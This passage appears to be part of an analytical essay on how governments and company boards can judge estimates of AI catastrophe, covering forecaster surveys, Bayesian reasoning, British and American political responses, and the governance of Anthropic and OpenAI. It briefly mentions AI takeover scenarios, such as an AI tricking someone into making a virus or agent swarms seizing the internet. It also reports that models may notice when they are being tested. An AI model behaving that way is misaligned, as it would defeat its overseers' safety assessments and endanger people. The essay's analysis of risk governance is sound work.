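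Marcus and his opponents disagree less than their language suggests. He writes that even 10 to 20 years would not be long to prepare, and that whole range falls within Lifland's original 80% interval. *My AI Opinions*, an Astral Codex Ten post by an AI 2027 co-author, gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

Other sceptics have added conditions to their forecasts. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on* (2026) maintains that AI will change society gradually, like earlier technologies, unless there is a discontinuity such as AI improving itself. Stating that exception is honest, but the view will be hard to score unless its supporters agree in advance what would count as one.

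Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, had argued that the wait would be several decades. He and Lifland disagreed less about how fast benchmark scores would rise than about what can be inferred from them, so a near-perfect mathematics score need not change Erdil's mind. Rapid revenue growth is more relevant to his case because it suggests that customers find the systems useful.

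## How governments judge estimates of AI catastrophe that cannot yet be checked

An estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone is harder to judge than a forecast of when AI will reach some level of skill, which eventually turns out right or wrong. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to credit the adviser. If it doesn't, an adviser who put the chance at 10% may still have been right. In September 2026 several researchers publicly gave such estimates. President Trump responded by dismissing the need for guardrails, while British ministers came to rely mainly on a warning worded by their own AI institute.

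### The September warnings and the spread of estimates

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies whether AI systems will act as people intend, publicly backed him. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this was not Anthropic's official figure and that Hubinger called the risk from present models low.

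Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told the BBC that a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports.

Some of the highest estimates come from people who have worked for governments. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, before he co-founded a research organisation called Resolution. In an essay for Time, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. When an interviewer for 80,000 Hours described his government post as advisory, Irving replied that he had been "part of the government". He said he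 had left the post for family reasons.

Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, David Krueger, who helped set up the British institute, thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

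Groups of forecasters have given much lower figures. The 2022 tournament that asked experts and superforecasters about AI benchmarks also asked them about extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology by two critics of such estimates, gives the results. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, some of whom answered a similar question.

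| Source of estimate | Event | Deadline or condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or similarly severe loss of human power | No deadline | 5% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | About 10% |
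| Irving | AI kills all humans | No exact deadline | About 50% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | If people build AI as fast as possible | About 50% |
| Krueger | Extinction | If governments do not change course | Above 50% |

The experts in the tournament also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more.

The gap between the groups and the individuals is wider than it looks from the percentages, because the deadlines differ. If the experts' 3% were spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, it would be about 0.4% a decade, and Hubinger's figure would be at least 25 times as high. That comparison probably exaggerates the disagreement, since few people expect the danger to be the same in every decade. The tournament took place before several years of rapid progress, which both groups had underestimated, so a new tournament might produce higher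 figures.

Some of the estimates are conditional, so later events may not test them. If governments slowed AI development because of Christiano's warning and no takeover followed, his estimate would remain untested, because it applied only if nobody slowed down. The winter peaks on the British Covid graph became impossible to check for the same reason.

Estimates also change when people repeat them. The Irish Times reported a forecast of a more than 10% chance of extinction "by 2030", but Hubinger had said within a decade. If the risk is constant over time, a 10% chance over ten years means about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. The mistake may come from confusing Hubinger's estimate with a remark by Coxon, who said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

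Hinton has given more than one figure. *The Problem* quotes him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that the risk was more than 50%. Both could be honest if the lower figure allows for the views of colleagues who disagree with him. A minister would need to know whether it does, because averaging such an estimate with the sceptics' estimates would count the sceptics' views twice.

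### How little survival can show

Suppose a minister is 80% sure that an adviser's view is right, and the rival view is that AI poses almost no risk of extinction. The table applies Bayes' rule to different estimates of that risk, spreading each evenly over ten years.

| Adviser's estimate for the decade | Minister's trust after three years of survival | Minister's trust after ten years of survival |
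|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| 10% | 79.5% | 78.3% |
| 50% | 77.3% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 74.5% | 28.6% |

If three years pass without a catastrophe, the minister's trust in someone who said 10% should barely change. Even a whole decade without one should lower that trust by less than two points. Only an estimate close to certainty would lose most of its support.

Humanity would have to survive about 28 such decades for its survival to favour the rival view by 20 to 1. Nobody can speed up this test because there is only one human species, whereas an intelligence agency could collect 28 comparable coup forecasts in a few years because there are many countries.

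The early years may not test Irving's estimate of the danger. He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, but accepts that it could take ten. If the danger begins only when superintelligence exists, reaching 2029 without it would be evidence against his expected date but no reason to change his estimate of the danger.

An adviser who warns of extinction also can't recover from an apparent false alarm by later being proved right. In the coup example, one warning that came true made up for almost six that didn't, but nobody would be left to record a correct warning of extinction. For the same reason, nobody could show that advisers who called the risk negligible were wrong about extinction. Reputation therefore does little to discourage exaggeration or complacency.

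Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks estimates of AI catastrophe fall outside science. She told Scripps News (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*) that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong. Her objection is much stronger against estimates of extinction than against estimates of coups. No single event can falsify a 10% chance of a coup either, but coups happen often enough for a forecaster to build up a record.

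### The argument for ignoring the numbers

The most detailed case against using these estimates is a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who research AI at Princeton and write *AI as Normal Technology*. In the essay, which they reissued in September 2026, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

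One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, but no comparable cases exist for superintelligent AI. Forecasters have tried using the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species instead. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is evidence of whether people will build such a system or lose control of it.

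Another approach is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* gives an example from 1942, when physicists on the atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the air would carry energy away faster than the reaction released it, so the reaction could not sustain itself. Nobody has comparable equations for how a superintelligent machine would behave.

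That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster might defend with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that ordinary records can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. AI as Normal Technology calculates that, even with the Brier score, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

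The trillion figure depends on how they set up the comparison. The two forecasters answer different questions, and only about 1% of those questions concern events rare enough for the flaw to matter. A reviewer could look only at rare events. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, the results would favour, by about 20 to 1, a rival who had given each a one-in-a-million chance. A reviewer can therefore detect that someone exaggerates small risks if there are many to check. But a good record on rare wars or epidemics might not carry over to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about comparable cases still applies.

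They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who fear extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The AI Impacts survey could have a similar problem if worried researchers were more willing to reply.

Scoring rules could push the figures up as well. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The middle value is 0.1%, but the forecaster expects the best result under a proper scoring rule by reporting the average, about 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value might better reflect what we mean by a true belief. But Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument implies that a minister choosing between policies needs the average, because it gives proper weight to the possibility that the risk is 10%.

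Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is about political legitimacy. A government that restricts what people and companies may do has to explain why, and "an expert's intuition was 10%" is a poor explanation to give someone who is harmed by the restriction. They do not object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise or as help for private decisions. They want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger.

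Officials may also misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. Her remark resembles the Israeli official's view that a ten-point rise in the risk of war was small.

In a new preface for policymakers, AI as Normal Technology contrasts these figures with almost every other quantitative forecast because they do not come from a "validated model or method". That contrast is too sharp, since Michael Morell's 60% for Abbottabad didn't come from a validated model either, and Obama still had to decide. But Morell had long experience of similar intelligence problems, and nobody has such experience with superintelligence.

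### Why a government may need an estimate anyway

Uncertainty about the risk also makes it hard to be confident that a government should do nothing, as Aryeh Englander pointed out in a comment on the original essay at AI Snake Oil. He asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be sure, if nobody can estimate the danger, that restricting AI was unnecessary and would probably make things worse. He agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

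A government that refuses to use a number still acts as if the risk were above or below some level. Suppose a safety research programme would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and a government would pay for it if it saved at least 80,000 lives on average. With 8.3 billion people alive, it would meet that standard if the risk were above about 0.01%. Even the superforecasters' median estimate was nearly 40 times that, so the government could approve the programme without settling whose estimate is right.

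A worldwide pause in AI development would cost far more than the research programme. If the government would accept a pause only when the risk was above 5%, its decision would depend on which estimate it used, because the tournament experts' median is below 5% and Hubinger's estimate is above it. The estimates therefore differ far too much to settle whether to pause, although they are close enough to settle the decision on the research programme.

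This calculation is weak because it relies on a guess that the programme would cut the risk by a tenth. The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a similar calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), writing that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives on average. The multiplication is right, but almost any project looks worthwhile if someone credits it with a 0.1% reduction. Gowers is still unsure how worried to be, which is one reason he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute. He also wanted more people to work on the question.

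*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends giving probabilities for rare and distant events. Molly Hickman disclosed that she worked at Metaculus, a forecasting platform. She argues, among other things, that probabilities make advisers accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. This works for forecasts of intermediate milestones, but not for forecasts of extinction itself.

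A minister can also use numbers to find out where advisers disagree. The table breaks two invented estimates into steps. Each figure is the chance of that step if the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Worried adviser | Sceptical adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI within ten years | 60% | 60% |
| It tries to remove humans from power | 40% | 20% |
| It succeeds and kills everyone | 40% | 2% |
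| All three | 9.6% | 0.24% |

These two advisers agree about how fast AI will improve. They disagree mostly about whether a hostile system could overcome practical obstacles, so the minister should ask about that. Experts disagree about it too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that making one involves many delicate steps and that an attempt would probably fail.

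An estimate made by multiplying three guesses is still a guess, but the minister can replace a guess they reject and see how the result changes. This is impossible when the estimate is only "more likely than not".

Irving writes that he is "not claiming precision" with his 50% estimate and that it reflects several basic unresolved disagreements. That suggests he has too little evidence to lean either way, so a minister should ask what evidence would change the estimate and how soon it could arrive. Irving says it may not arrive until it is too late to change course.

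### How American politicians responded

Some American politicians acted before Hubinger gave his estimate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to AI companies in August asking them to pause development because of catastrophic risks. He then introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

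Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two narrower bills in the week of the warnings. One creates a framework for independent organisations to verify that AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Legislators must have drafted both before Coxon resigned, so they are poor evidence that the warnings persuaded anyone. Both are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend than Sanders's bill is, because better auditing could be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

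President Trump rejected the idea of guardrails in September, a year after his advisers had declared the fast AI forecasts wrong. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He treats winning the AI race against China as a national priority. His post did not dispute any particular estimate, so we can't tell from it how low he thinks the risk is. A president could believe in a 10% risk and still refuse to slow down if he thought China would go ahead anyway.

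Critics also questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. Axios noted that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, as either a public relations disaster or a marketing ploy. A company that frightens people about AI also advertises how powerful its products are, and might welcome regulation that keeps out smaller rivals. These are fair reasons to discount an employee's estimate somewhat, but they apply less to Irving and Krueger, who had worked on the problem inside government.

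### What Burnham told Parliament

On the day of Hubinger's post, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham took a question in the House of Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safer. He didn't endorse or reject a 10% risk of extinction.

Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, argued that the government did not need to settle whether AI threatened catastrophe before acting. In a letter quoted by LBC, he said opinions ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype", but "either way, governments must now step in." He wanted an international treaty on superintelligence. His argument doesn't hold for every policy. A treaty that only required testing might be worth having even if the warnings were hype, but one that stopped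 development would then be hard to justify.

By the end of November Burnham sounded more worried. On 30 November he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said the world was approaching a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles that he wanted other countries to accept:

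- People must be able to control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- The public must be confident that AI is a force for good.

He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. None of this requires a precise estimate of extinction risk, and the principles would be reasonable at either 0.38% or 50%. Irving wants a pause now, though, and someone who believed the higher figure would probably find the principles inadequate.

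Burnham based his warning on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). He read MPs a passage in which they say they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. In another passage, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they warn that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

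The passage Burnham read out is nearly impossible to score. "Could" fits a chance of 2% or 80%, so the directors would look right whatever happened. Officials could emphasise "highly uncertain" if they wanted to delay action, or "we believe" if they wanted to act. News reports soon altered the caveat. The Associated Press wrote that the institute was "not certain", a much weaker caveat than "highly uncertain". International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* applied the uncertainty to the pace of progress instead of to the whole conclusion.

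The warning about safety techniques is more useful than an estimate of the chance of disaster because it describes the evidence, which outside experts can examine now by asking developers to show that their methods work on more capable systems. A minister can also defend a testing requirement to the public by pointing out that a company has no proof its safeguards work, without having to defend a 10% estimate of catastrophe.

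### Whom ministers believe

British ministers give fairly consistent reasons for trusting the AI Security Institute. When it published its first major report on AI capabilities, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of the government's thinking, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Parallel Parliament records him telling Parliament in March 2026 that part of the institute's job was to make the evaluation of AI risks more rigorous and reliable. The institute tests models itself, so it has direct evidence of what they can do now. Its view of future systems still depends on judgement, and ministers could easily trust that judgement as much as its test results.

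Officials also seem to care who delivers the evidence. Irving told 80,000 Hours that "sometimes governments only listen to governments". He and his colleagues at the institute would present its research to other governments alongside work by independent groups such as METR. He found that officials paid more attention to this combined research than they would have if those groups had approached them directly. This is one insider's recollection, but it suggests that officials can find the same research more credible when another government presents it.

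Burnham also consulted people whose companies would have to follow any rules he made. In the days before his appearance he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. They know things about unreleased models that nobody outside their companies can know. The independent evaluation by the institute that Burnham offered would help him check what they told him about their models, but not their views on extinction.

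In Sah and colleagues' second study, confidence helped advisers when people couldn't see how accurate they had been, and nobody can see how accurate an extinction estimate is. Gaertig and Simmons's participants rated advisers lower for saying they were not sure, but not for giving percentages. If ministers react the same way, Hinton's 10% will not hurt his credibility, but his admission that nobody knows how to estimate the risk will lower it somewhat, even though the admission is arguably more important for them to hear. These experiments are only a rough guide to how ministers judge a Nobel laureate.

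### The international report

Governments also share a source of scientific advice on AI, the International AI Safety Report. It came from a summit in November 2023, where Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced an international panel to report on the state of AI science. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) compared the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and named Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist, as chair. Every country at the summit had agreed to nominate experts.

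The first full edition, in January 2025, described experts as divided over whether people might lose control of AI. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought the chance was modest but the possible harm great enough to deserve attention. A House of Lords Library briefing also describes the likelihood and severity of a loss of control as uncertain.

This approach avoids the false precision that Narayanan and Kapoor complain about, and it doesn't use an average that hides disagreement. But "modest" could mean 1% or 15%, and a minister can't tell from the description how many experts hold each view. The tournament's figures were more informative here, because they showed that half the AI experts gave estimates between 0.25% and 12%. A panel could publish its members' estimates in the same way without endorsing any of them.

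Bengio has been much blunter when speaking for himself. International Business Times quotes him as calling the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity". Taken literally, with one bullet in six chambers, that would be a risk of about 17%. He presumably didn't mean it as an estimate, but a minister who reads the report he chairs and also hears this remark may wonder which to believe.

### Warnings that can be tested sooner

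Some of the same advisers have also made claims that ministers will be able to check by the end of 2027. In September Amodei raised the possibility that AI agents working as a swarm would seize much of the internet in the next six months to a year, according to Homeland Security News Wire. International Business Times UK reports that Coxon told the BBC he expected a "large, large number of hacking incidents" in 2027.

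A minister could learn much more from these predictions than from humanity's survival. Suppose a major attack by AI agents by the end of 2027 has a 60% chance on the worried adviser's view and a 20% chance on the rival view. If the minister starts out 80% sure that the worried adviser is right, an attack should raise that to about 92%. A year without one should lower it to about 67%. Ten years of survival would justify the same fall for an adviser who had put the risk of extinction at 50%.

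Narayanan and Kapoor think that skill at predicting AI milestones is real evidence about an adviser, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects such forecasts. A correct prediction about AI hacking would show that the adviser understood how quickly the systems were becoming dangerous, but it would not confirm an estimate of extinction risk, because it would leave open whether AI could kill everyone.

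Both warnings are worded too vaguely to be judged easily against what happens. Amodei said only that a takeover of the internet "could" happen, and Coxon did not say how many attacks would count as a large number. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, so a number that seemed large in September might be ordinary by 2027. Coxon could name a minimum number of confirmed attacks, and Amodei could give a probability and specify how many computers the agents would have to control.

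## How company boards judge advisers on AI risk

Company directors who misjudge a warning about AI may have to answer to a court, while ministers answer to Parliament and voters. The possibility of a lawsuit affects what directors want from an adviser. Anthropic and OpenAI, like most large American companies, are registered in Delaware, where courts mainly examine how directors reached a decision and seldom whether it was right.

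### The legal test

Under Delaware's business judgement rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed a decision would serve the company. Courts will not judge whether the decision was wise unless a shareholder who sues overcomes that presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest or gross negligence.

Directors can be found negligent for a careless process even when the result is good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company for well above its market price. They decided in about two hours, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, and Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. The state soon let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith.

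Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or outside experts. The directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within the adviser's expertise, and the company must have chosen the adviser with reasonable care. Directors therefore have good reason to ask about an adviser's qualifications and to keep the report. The statute doesn't require the adviser to give a probability.

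Directors must also monitor the company. Under *Caremark* (1996), they can be liable if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win such cases, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. The company had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report safety problems to it.

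These tests protect directors from hindsight bias better than a test of results would. Suppose 50 boards each approve a product after careful experts put the chance of a disaster at 2%. On average, one board will have a disaster, but a court that looks only at the process should treat it like the other 49. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, refusing to hold them liable for failing to predict the future. Hindsight can still influence what a judge regards as a warning, a risk the L'Aquila trial judge also faced.

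It is uncertain how far the duty to monitor covers AI catastrophe. Delaware judges have applied it mostly to companies that broke the law, and have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks. California's SB 53 gives shareholders a legal duty to cite, because it requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic's directors would also struggle to argue that safety is a side issue, because the company told investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

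Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But only shareholders can sue the directors for getting that balance wrong, and they may care more about the share price than about the dangers of AI.

### Whether the test protects the adviser

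The law on relying on experts protects the directors but not the expert. A board that defends itself by saying it relied on its head of safety also presents that person as the one to blame.

An adviser who is a company officer may also be personally liable. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers also have a duty to report serious warnings within their area of responsibility. Delaware lets companies shield directors from more claims than officers. If a head of safety knowingly kept a serious warning from the board, shareholders might have a stronger case against that officer than against the directors.

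This gives the adviser a reason to warn early and in writing. The directors' incentives are less clear. If the head of safety writes that a model has a 5% chance of enabling a major attack, a shareholder's lawyer can quote the figure after an attack. "The risk remains low" would be harder to use against the board. But a record showing that directors discussed the 5%, asked what would reduce it and explained why they went ahead would be good evidence of an informed decision. The law may therefore lead anxious boards to prefer vague advice and careful boards to prefer numbers. There seems to be no research on which effect is stronger.

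### Experiments on advisers as cover

Managers may follow advice they think is poor because it gives them someone to blame. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested this in *Managerial advice-taking* (2023) with managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland who controlled a budget and supervised at least one person. Of 225 managers, 143 passed the comprehension checks.

Each manager played the head of a walking-aid manufacturer and forecast the next year's sales. An adviser, described as either a marketing expert or an AI, recommended a figure. The researchers had made this figure inaccurate on purpose, using a method that lags behind rising sales. Managers could see the adviser's past errors and change the recommended figure.

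Managers normally had to write a justification of at least 200 characters if their final forecast missed by more than 10%. But managers in some groups learned that they would be exempt if they left the adviser's figure unchanged.

| Adviser | Cover for the manager | Average change to the adviser's figure | Average error of the final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | No | 5.05% | 16.98% |
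| Marketing expert | Yes | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI | No | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI | Yes | 5.99% | 16.97% |

With a human adviser, managers who had cover changed the bad forecast only about half as much as managers without it (p = .008). Their final forecasts were slightly less accurate, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = .09 on a one-sided test). Cover from an AI adviser had no such effect. The difference between human and AI advisers narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .059), so the experiment is not firm evidence that managers find people easier to blame than AI.

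Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers doubted whether their superiors would accept that an algorithm was to blame. Among managers who could blame an AI, those who felt more comfortable interacting with such systems changed its forecast less (4.48%, compared with 6.85% for those who felt less comfortable). This difference was also uncertain (p = .071).

The managers had little money at stake. Each percentage point of accuracy was worth about three euro cents, so those with a human scapegoat gave up roughly five cents on average. Some may have just wanted to avoid writing. Aschauer and colleagues reply that laziness should have had the same effect with an AI adviser, but this relies on the difference between the results for human and AI advisers, which is uncertain. After the comprehension checks, 87 managers remained without a scapegoat and only 56 with one, so the groups may also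 have differed in other ways.

A director approving an AI model has far more at stake than the five cents in the experiment, and so has a stronger motive both to avoid blame and to get the decision right. The experiment can't show which motive would matter more, but it suggests that a board's willingness to follow an adviser is weak evidence that it believes the adviser.

Having an adviser to blame may also do little to ease a person's own conscience. *Kicking yourself* (Woolley and Sah, 2025) describes five studies in which participants chose between two lotteries, one with clearly better prizes. Some first heard from an adviser who knew no more than they did and recommended the worse lottery. One study took place in person with 200 people and physical prizes, and the other four took place online with up to 1,200 people each. In four of the five studies, participants won the lowest possible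 prize, 10 cents.

Participants who had received the bad advice felt more to blame than those who had chosen alone. They thought about how easily they could have ignored the advice, which made them feel more in control of the outcome. They did not blame the adviser more.

The two experiments measured different things. In the forecasting task, following the adviser removed a superior's penalty, and managers with this protection also felt less responsible for their forecasts. In the lotteries, nobody else judged the participants, who rated their own responsibility after losing. A director who privately doubts a reassuring safety report but votes with management might therefore be safe in court and still feel worse after an accident than one who had received no report. This is speculative because the lottery adviser was not an expert, and a director can more reasonably defer to someone who knows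 more.

### What reaches Anthropic's directors

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. After these decisions, the report and the colleagues' comments go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors.

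The board and the trust normally receive the decision but don't have to approve it. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the danger that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' AI already poses. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this requirement as extra oversight for special cases.

Sending the internal comments to the board is a useful safeguard because directors can see where the experts disagreed, as readers of the 2002 estimate on Iraq could from its dissents. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. If managers failed to pass on a serious warning one time in five, the anonymous route also failed one time in five, and the failures were independent, both would fail only one time in 25. But if staff feared for their jobs, both routes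 might fail together.

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, approves the reports and also sits on the board that receives them. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, so they have to rely heavily on advisers to interpret technical evidence. TheZvi makes a similar criticism of the trust in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calling it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

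### What reaches OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the company's rules for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and ask for reports.

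The committee gained stronger powers when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee would be able to stop a release, and that directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. On paper, this is stricter than the balance Anthropic's directors have to strike. The committee still has to be told about a danger before it can stop a release because of it.

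### Probabilities, thresholds and words

Both companies mostly describe severe risk to the public in words or by whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) says its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but its policy calls for an overall assessment without requiring a probability or a range. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". One director could read that as 1% and another as one in a million. Hubinger's personal estimate of the extinction risk, above 10%, is easier to interpret.

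OpenAI's warnings about its Astra model show how a threshold works. In August 2026 the company slowed the release because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September the company had concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold and planned to limit the most powerful capabilities to trusted testers at first.

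The August warning looks prescient but, like the British institute's "could", it would not have been wrong if further tests had cleared Astra. With a threshold, directors know what to do next because the company has decided in advance which precautions go with it. But a model just below the threshold and one far below it can look the same to the board. An adviser could also give the chance that the model has already crossed the threshold.

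The evidence behind such a probability may be poor. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also conceded in a draft of its prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, that models may notice when researchers are testing them, which limits its ability to assess their safety. A board needs such statements about analytic confidence alongside the estimated probability, because a director who hears only that a model passed its tests won't know that it may have recognised them as tests.

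The 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's October 2026 registration filing are a poor substitute for an adviser's probability ranges. Companies list risks broadly because shareholders can sue over serious omissions, so the list does not show which risks the directors think are likely.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-known dispute between an AI company's board and its main source of information came in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits.

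Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares, opposed the directors almost at once and campaigned for Altman's return. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the company reinstated him after five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned. The board had offered little public explanation, so employees and investors had little evidence for judging its reasons.

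OpenAI's new board later commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the reviewers found that the old board removed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also criticised the board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

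In a podcast interview that May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, said he was disappointed that she was revisiting the matter, and he repeated the review's conclusion that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal.

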